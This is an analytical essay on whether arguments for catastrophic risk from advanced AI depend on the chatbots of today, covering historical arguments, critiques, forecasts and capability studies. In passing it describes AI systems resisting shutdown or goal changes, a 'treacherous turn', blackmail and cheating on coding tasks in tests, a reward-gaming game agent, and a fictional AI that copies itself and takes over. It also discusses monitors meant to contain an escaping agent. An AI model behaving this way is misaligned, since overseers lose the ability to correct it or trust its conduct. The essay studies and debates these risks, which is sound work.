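# Risk from advanced AI and the chatbots of today: how far the two can be separated, and what striking products do to public concern

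## What is being told apart, and why did ChatGPT make the question pressing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as answering questions, writing programs or planning a journey. Most people now encounter it as a chatbot. Some scientists and philosophers have worried for decades that developers might be unable to control advanced AI, meaning future systems at least as capable as people across most tasks. That worry predates modern chatbots, but it reached a mass audience only after one of them, ChatGPT, became a household name.

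Many people began to take advanced AI seriously after using ChatGPT, while others look at a chatbot's blunders and conclude that there is little to fear. People who were worried before ChatGPT often reply that their concern was never about chatbots. They are making a *separation claim*, that the case for risk from advanced AI does not depend on what present chatbots can do or how they behave. If this claim is right, neither foolish nor brilliant answers from a chatbot show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

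One question is whether the argument for risk from advanced AI depends on chatbots, which is a matter of logic and evidence. Another is how striking or disappointing products affect the concern of experts and the public. That depends on how people react, which may have little to do with how the products should affect their concern. A third, practical question is whether concern that comes before the danger helps anyone prepare or does harm of its own.

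### Four things that share one name

Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strength of the connections. The *GPT-4 System Card* from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes two stages of training. The network first learns to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. Developers then train it further on human judgements, so that it produces answers people prefer. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI turned the rankings into a reward signal for more training (OpenAI, 2022). Developers of newer models also train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and teach them to write out intermediate steps before answering.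 Because training continues after next-word prediction, "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of a current model.

A *product* is what the public can use, and it differs from the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. A company can also sell one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to any user. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains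 in coding and robotics*. If Fable refuses to help a user with a cyberattack, the user learns that a safeguard exists but little about what the model could do without it.

Laboratories also have models that they have trained but not released. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, so the chatbot that astonished the public was already behind OpenAI's best model. There was a similar gap in 2025, when an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Outsiders see little of this unreleased work. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic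 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative because, the company said, the details could help competitors move faster.

Future systems are a different matter again, because nobody can test them. The best-known label for them is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions vary, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted areas of cognition. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) sets a much higher standard, describing systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Even the lower standard is hard to meet,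 because a system must reach it in every area. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies it to systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025, and they fail, partly because they were poor at storing long-term memories, however much they knew.

*Superintelligence* is further off. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Some people expect LLMs to lead there, while others think it will take a new *paradigm*, a broad way of building AI that uses different basic methods. A *timeline* is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. Someone can hold the separation claim about the danger and still change their timeline because of chatbots.

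The central issue in the risk arguments is *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Small failures are easy to find. The Brookings commentary describes a program that was rewarded for points in a racing game and learned to circle around collecting them instead of trying to win. The same kind of error could have far worse consequences in a much more capable system. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of a global disaster, and *existential risk* is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

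A judgement about one of these things need not apply to another. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the same models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the first is about the risk from present models and the second is a warning about where they are heading.

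### From early warnings to agents

People worried about machines cleverer than themselves long before modern chatbots existed. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, Vernor Vinge predicted a technological singularity in 1993, and in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking joined the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell in a public warning about superintelligent systems.

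OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, warning that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or nonsensical. The number of people who used it anyway surprised the industry. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by UBS analysts that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. The ChatGPT figure is an outside estimate rather than a company count, but its use undoubtedly grew fast.

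AI had been used for years in recommendations and content filters, where few people noticed it. ChatGPT made it visible and let people talk to it. A year after the launch, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni said in a Bloomberg article, republished by the magazine Financial Advisor, that in 2022 people at business conferences asked what artificial intelligence was, but in 2023 they knew and were worried that it would "take over the world". This is one speaker's impression and does not show how far opinion moved in general. It does show why the separation claim is worth examining, since people jumped almost directly from a program that drafts emails to a machine that rules the planet.

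Two public appeals followed within six months. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It was dated 22 March and came out days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or to end AI research in general. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with experts including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. The other signatories saw it only when invited to sign. The web page now shows 31,810 signatures. Pranksters falsely added some names in the first days, and the institute acknowledged this before tightening its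 checks.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the second appeal, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote in a preamble that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and that they hoped a short text might open up discussion (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

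The pause letter rests in part on what current systems could do. It described AI as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", cited early studies of GPT-4 in support, and listed propaganda and lost jobs beside the loss of control of civilisation. Someone who thought GPT-4 overrated had a reason not to sign. The extinction statement makes no claim about any existing system, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) places the danger in "advanced, future AI systems". The statement's argument is therefore much closer to the separation claim, but its reception was still tied to chatbots, since it is hard to imagine the same sentence getting the same coverage in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

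Signing the extinction statement was also weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than the headlines suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a ranking of priorities that put AI in the same category as pandemics. He also quoted Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who guessed, without a survey, that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would take a significant scientific advance. If they were right, many signatories already distinguished the chatbot from the danger.

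By 2025 developers were turning chatbots into *agents*, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Researchers estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. Late that year the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Over 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the total has since passed 134,000. This time the appeal concerned a kind of system that did not exist, and it did not use an existing product as a benchmark.

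The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. That judgement rests on research from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In testing before its release in November 2026, the model behind Fable and Mythos solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarises METR's estimates for Anthropic. METR's central estimate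 is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up.

### How much an observation should count

People who saw ChatGPT in 2022, or Fable in 2026, had to decide how far to change their minds. Probability theory has a simple rule for this:

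posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a hypothesis before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a neighbour is due back from holiday tomorrow, and you think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that she has come home early. Then you see a light in her window one evening. The chance of a light is 90% if she is home and 30% if she is away, since she sometimes leaves a lamp on a timer. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, which is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. It is now much more likely that she is home, but she is still probably away.

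A dark window would also have been evidence. Its probability is 10% if she is home and 70% if she is away, a ratio of 1:7, so the odds would fall from 1:4 to 1:28, or about 3%. But her car in the drive is not evidence if she always travels by train, since it would be there either way. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay the same however vivid the sight of the car.

The size of the change depends on that ratio, and surprise and repetition are both poor guides to it. If ten people on the street tell you that the neighbour is back, and all ten saw the same lit window, you have only one piece of evidence. Treating their reports as separate evidence can start an *availability cascade*, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, and so spreads further. The neighbour may be home, but people's growing confidence is not further evidence of it.

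## Does the case for danger depend on anything chatbots do?

The classic argument that advanced AI could be dangerous has five premises:

1. Machines more capable than people at almost every mental task are possible.
2. Someone will build them.
3. Such machines will pursue goals, at least in the sense in which a chess program pursues a win.
4. People will find it hard to give the machines the right goals, and hard to check which goals they have.
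5. If the machines' goals conflict with human wishes, the machines could prevail.

If all five premises are true, anyone who builds such a machine risks a permanent loss of human control, and perhaps human extinction. None of the premises is about chatbots, but that alone does not prove the separation claim, because chatbots could still be the best evidence for or against a premise.

The argument also covers only one route to disaster, loss of control. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Misuse requires only an obedient machine, not one with goals of its own. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. If the worry is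 misuse, what a chatbot will explain to a novice is direct evidence of danger, so the separation claim fails there and is plausible only for loss of control.

### The argument before language models

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the first and last premises in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's warning that a thinking machine might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Turing considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even if this worked, people should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He did not explain in this passage why a machine's goals would differ from its makers' goals.

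The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to an explanation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with an existing program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it, which counted against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. Wiener also worried that a machine might act so fast that people would understand what it was doing only after it had finished, when it was too late to intervene.

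Wiener then asked what happens if such a machine has slightly the wrong purpose. Nobody can train a program on real nuclear wars, so the military would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the program may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is premise 4, and Wiener reached it partly by studying the machines of the day, so the argument has always drawn on some evidence, though it does not depend on evidence from language models.

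I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion" ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In the better-known 1965 version, which Gizmodo reprints, he derived the explosion from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The last step is weak because the definition does not rule out that each improvement is harder to find than the one before, in which case the process could slow down instead of exploding.

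The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reason that Turing had left out. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses that also appear in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could excel at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal.

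According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to count sand cannot do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a new goal it might leave the sand uncounted. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

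The orthogonality thesis is weaker than it sounds because it concerns what is logically possible. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that it doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. To argue that bad goals are likely, he also needs the claim that engineers would find it easier to build a machine with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. Language models do bear on that claim. They have learned in detail what people value from training on human writing, long before anyone has built a superhuman machine with a simple goal. Learning what people value is different from acting on it, but engineers no longer have to write human values down from scratch, as they would have expected to in 2012.

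Bostrom's paper uses ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as an example of a very dumb system that people credit with a mind.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares took from language models

The best-known recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the two are not concerned about any existing system. But they claim that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", though not that every possible superintelligence would be fatal.

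That condition ties the book to language models. Nobody can tell what a trained LLM will do in a new situation by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". They compare training to natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. In the same way, training that rewards helpfulness might produce a system that pursues a strange goal which merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

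The outline of the argument is still Wiener's and Bostrom's. Yudkowsky and Soares add a reason to believe premise 4, based on how developers make chatbots rather than on how chatbots behave. If companies switched to programs that engineers could read line by line, that reason would disappear, no matter how the resulting chatbots behaved.

*What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, a page in the book's online supplement, addresses nearly the same question. It says that people who work on AI policy probably do not need to know the matrix calculations inside an LLM. They do benefit from knowing that a handful of people at Google invented the transformer, the design that made current LLMs possible, because another small group could make the next breakthrough. They should also know that training a model and running it are separate phases today. A treaty could set different rules for each phase, but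 negotiators would have to be ready to rewrite it if a new algorithm merged the two.

Some of the supplement's other points are less convincing. It suggests that people will more easily see why AI will not stay at its present level if they know that LLMs have only about 1% as many adjustable numbers as a human brain has synapses. This is weak support, because nobody knows how many of these numbers are worth one synapse. Its example of developers' ignorance is better. The inventors of one improvement to the transformer wrote that they could not explain why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

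Reviewers complain that the book leaves some of its premises undefended. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds it more up to date than the pair's earlier writing but less coherent. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies two assumptions that the book barely argues for. The first, a strong form of premise 3, is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. This is a claim about what to do, so a person could accept all five premises and still reject it.

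### Which premises do today's systems bear on?

It helps to split the overall risk into two factors:

risk = P(someone builds it) × P(disaster, if someone builds it)

Premises 1 and 2 determine the first factor, and premises 3 to 5 determine the second. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a company will build superintelligence by a certain date, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, which makes the overall risk 4%. If an impressive new product then leads them to raise the first figure to 80%, their estimate of the overall risk doubles to 8%, although they have learned nothing about whether such a machine would be dangerous. The separation claim can therefore hold for the second factor but not for the overall risk.

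Premise 1 does not depend on chatbots. Human brains are physical objects, and Kraus reports the book's argument that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. Still, recent systems have made the premise much easier to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI named Sable, which is brilliant at mathematics and later steals a copy of itself and starts a plague as it takes over the world. The model behind Fable and Mythos has solved open problems in physics, but nothing like Sable's crimes has followed. Its success is strong evidence for premise 1 and also shows that a system can be brilliant at science without acting as Sable does.

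For premise 2, the main evidence is what companies intend. The review in The Argument quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that people were "about to find out" how far beyond human-level intelligence they could go. Chatbots can also make superintelligence more likely by attracting money to the field, even if we can learn nothing from them about what superintelligence would do. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the interest is ChatGPT.

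People can also accept the danger but deny that it is near. The July 2025 Brookings commentary called it extremely risky to develop superintelligence before researchers make progress on alignment, but argued that there was plenty of time, because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic have since made that second argument outdated, but they don't affect the warning about alignment. People also disagree about whether LLMs themselves can reach human level, but that mostly affects when and how AI would get there.

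Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and the review argues that this definition assumes the conclusion. Google Maps, for example, predicts commute times but cannot clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good prediction sometimes requires action, such as running a physics experiment. The reviewer replies that a weather model that ran experiments would make better forecasts but still not control the weather.

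The reviewer is right about intelligence in general, but premise 3 only requires that people build some machines with goals. Companies are doing this deliberately because they want AI employees that can work unsupervised. The reviewer also asserts that LLMs cannot act in the world and that the planning parts of an agent are ordinary readable code. Neither is true of today's agents, in which the trained network itself chooses the next step. We don't yet know whether such systems will keep goals over months and across unrelated tasks, or whether companies will end up with what many people expect, a much better ChatGPT. Today's agents are direct evidence on this question, so someone who holds the separation claim cannot ignore them.

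People draw opposite conclusions about premise 4 from the same systems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison with evolution because natural selection could only adjust the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. (They run an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they are not neutral.) They think upbringing is a closer comparison, since a child who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to agree. They add that LLMs became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

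Kraus also points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it and run tests. These are good reasons to expect training to come closer to its target than evolution did. The disagreement is about how close it has to come. The review in The Argument observes that a chatbot asked for two plus two will answer four every time, but that chatbots have sometimes discouraged suicidal users from seeking help. If a superintelligence needs only the kind of reliability chatbots show in simple arithmetic, premise 4 looks weak. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it needs something much harder to achieve. How far good behaviour today carries over to more capable systems is a separate problem.

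Chatbots provide the least evidence about premise 5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, and point out that machines can think faster than people and copy themselves in minutes. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, because biology laboratories could tighten their security, cheap language models could monitor a more capable system, and billions of other AI agents might oppose it. The Reason review adds that some complex systems, such as markets and ecosystems, are hard for anyone to predict, however clever.

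The reviewer in The Argument, a parent, thinks human plans to contain a superintelligence are about as promising as a group of five-year-olds' plan to raid the cookies. The reviewer also doubts that people would follow a good plan if they had one, since they already paste large amounts of AI output into their computers and run it unsupervised. Today's products thus show how much access people will give to a system they do not understand, though they show little about how powerful a future machine would be.

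### Is the argument untestable?

Critics object that the argument for danger is not science if no present system could count against it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's version of this objection. Andreessen holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that the argument contradicts itself because it imagines machines clever enough to destroy the world but too limited to avoid blindly following a rule. The charge of contradiction is mistaken, because a machine could understand what its makers wanted without caring about it, just as a burglar understands that the owner wants to keep the jewellery.

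The charge that the theory can't be tested is more serious. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about training is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence and not about earlier systems. They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour from LLMs, which they call "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them to sound friendly. Yet they list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in cookies plans to poison everyone.

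Bad behaviour can legitimately count for more than good behaviour as evidence. Suppose one theory holds that training leaves strange goals in a model and predicts friendly behaviour in 95% of tests, while a rival theory predicts it in 99%. A single friendly result has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 99, which is almost no evidence, while an unfriendly one favours strange goals by 5 to 1. But in 1,000 independent tests the first theory predicts about 50 unfriendly results and the second about 10, so a count near 10 would be overwhelming evidence against strange goals. Critics can fairly ask Yudkowsky and Soares to commit to such figures in advance. They can also ask whether the tests are independent, since a model that can detect tests may behave the same way in all of them.

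Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead criticize the numbers that people attach to the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they point out that insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters can only guess.

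Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have training and a strong record in forecasting. The organisers paid participants to persuade one another for months, but few changed their minds. We also can't use track records to decide which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better.

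This is a strong case against basing a law on somebody's 10% estimate. It is just as strong against Yudkowsky's estimate, which he once told a New York Times columnist, of a 99.5% chance of death by AI, and against a confident claim that the risk is one in a million. It is weaker against the five premises, which include no probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful.

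The best reply to the objection is that people can test a conditional claim in parts. Engineers cannot wait for a record flood to find out whether a dam would survive it, so they test the concrete and measure how fast the spillway drains. Each of the five premises likewise has observations that would make it less likely:

| Premise | Observations that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| 1. More capable machines are possible | Progress stalls well below human level under several different methods, despite more money and computing power |
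| 2. Someone will build them | Governments enforce a ban, or narrow tools prove so profitable that companies stop pursuing general ones |
| 3. They will pursue goals | Systems outperform people at long research projects but never pursue anything beyond the request in front of them |
| 4. The goals are hard to set and check | Researchers plant hidden goals in models and independent teams keep finding and removing them, even as the models become more capable |
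| 5. The machines could prevail | In realistic trials, agents with orders to escape keep failing against much weaker monitors, and do no better as they improve |

A test also needs a rival theory that predicts something different. Many people once thought that AI would remain a passive tool, or that general AI was centuries away. Evidence from the past few years favours the argument over both views. Other people also expect highly capable agents but think they will turn out fine. Present systems give much less evidence for choosing between their view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. This is as much a problem for the optimists as for the pessimists, since both are making predictions about machines that nobody has built.

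Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before a machine is strong enough to win, and that the methods must then work the first time after it is. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, introduces the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. If that is possible, years of good results before the turn are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

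Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be one sharp moment. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct failures. Kraus also finds that the book does not clearly explain why there should be a clean break. The answer depends largely on how fast systems pass through the middle stage, and measurements of today's models are relevant to that. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests a shorter middle stage than people could have expected a year ago, but it is far from the overnight jump that would leave no middle stage.

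## If language models never reach human-level intelligence, does the danger go away?

The five premises don't require the dangerous machine to be a language model. Many people still find the limits of LLMs reassuring, reasoning that if LLMs can never match a person across the full range of cognitive work, then today's machines are harmless and dangerous ones are a long way off. Either of these conclusions could be true while the other is false.

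### Smith's case that LLMs have no way to kill us

The economist Noah Smith gave a plain version of the reassuring view in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, an essay on his blog Noahpinion. Smith allowed that AGI "might indeed kill us all", but he claimed that LLMs are not AGI and have no route to the same result.

Smith thought people misjudge chatbots because they judge one another by conversation. Someone who talks well can usually plan, tell fact from fiction and look after their own interests, so we assume that a fluent machine can too. Smith compared this to the gag in which a fake hand pokes out of a sleeve and everybody assumes there is an arm. He wrote that LLMs could not do physics, play Go or make art, that they ran only when a person prompted them, and that an LLM left running would probably just keep producing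 text.

Smith then listed ways humanity could die out quickly, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and considered whether an LLM could contribute to any of them. In Smith's view, nobody sensible would let a chatbot's answer launch missiles, and an LLM could not direct robots because they do not act by reading text. It could explain how to make a weapon, but only by repeating what was already in books or online, perhaps twice as fast as Google. It might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already do that, and a chatbot that started with smaller outrages would put everyone on guard.

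Readers objected that hardly anyone held the view Smith was attacking. One called it a strawman, saying that people who worried about AI saw LLMs as a milestone toward more powerful systems, and possibly a trigger for more investment. Another wrote that LLMs were a concern because they showed how fast the field was moving, how competition pushed companies to take risks, and how hard artificial agents were to control.

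The readers were largely right, and Smith had conceded that Yudkowsky would not expect the existing products to kill everyone. Both sides agreed that the chatbots of 2023 could not end the world, but these readers disputed the essay's claim that LLMs may not have brought AGI any closer.

### How Smith's claims have held up

The remark about physics has held up worst. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the hard part of a physics reasoning test. A model can top a ranking with a poor score, but the model behind Fable has also solved open problems about black holes.

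LLMs still mostly act only when somebody tells them to, but one instruction can now start a long chain of actions. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a programmer a question and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions and continues, although it is supposed to wait before consequential decisions. OpenAI is describing its own product, but agents normally work this way. A person who types one sentence in the morning and looks at the result in the evening has not controlled each step.

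Smith was wrong about robots, and in March 2023 a reader had already replied with a link to a descendant of an LLM that could operate one. A language model can control a robot by writing a program for it to run. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, and Fable 5.2 had 43. Astra played every tune correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

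Earlier results, from July 2026, looked worse. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns broad commands into coordinated movements. No model ever got a collapsed humanoid to its feet. The researchers also had to pause the simulation while models chose the next movement, because balancing in real time takes about 83 corrections a second and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds. The July and November tests used different tasks and tools, so comparing them does not cleanly measure progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the same benchmarks over time, and LLMs now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. They are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.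 Smith's robot army is a long way off, but these results contradict his claim that there was no way for an LLM to direct a robot.

His comparison with search engines has held up better, at least in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading LLMs of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The LLM group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

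So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made success less likely, to 2.62. That range includes a doubling, which Smith was too quick to dismiss. If ten people in a decade could make a catastrophic weapon without help, raising that number to twenty would matter a great deal. His conclusion holds only if the number who could make one without help is close to zero.

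LLMs make a much bigger difference when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that experts had taken. These results suggest that LLMs do more than speed up internet searches.

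The laboratory result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats from Hong's trial and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice, which removes one obstacle, but a novice with perfect instructions can still ruin a cell culture.

### What Smith believes now

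Smith has changed his mind, though much more about the AI that might come before superintelligence than about superintelligence itself. In December 2025 he was still "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he compared living alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger, and readers wrote to ask what had happened.

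Smith replied in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he would have been right in 2023 if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", because a chatbot is only one way to use an LLM. He had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and an easier one to learn because a computer can check whether the code works. A system that writes and runs its own code can do far more than talk. Smith still thinks a robot uprising is unlikely, but he now worries that AI could disable the software farm machinery depends on. His biggest worry is that somebody could order AI agents to design and release deadly viruses.

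In a 2026 interview, Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith put the chance that such agents bring about extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%. The tenfold rise in the title seems to be measured from the 1% that Smith said he would perhaps have given for collapse a few months earlier. The figure he gave at the time was 0.1%, for extinction alone. He also said he had argued with several chatbots until they raised their own estimates from 1.5% to 10%, so their higher estimates are weak evidence about the risk.

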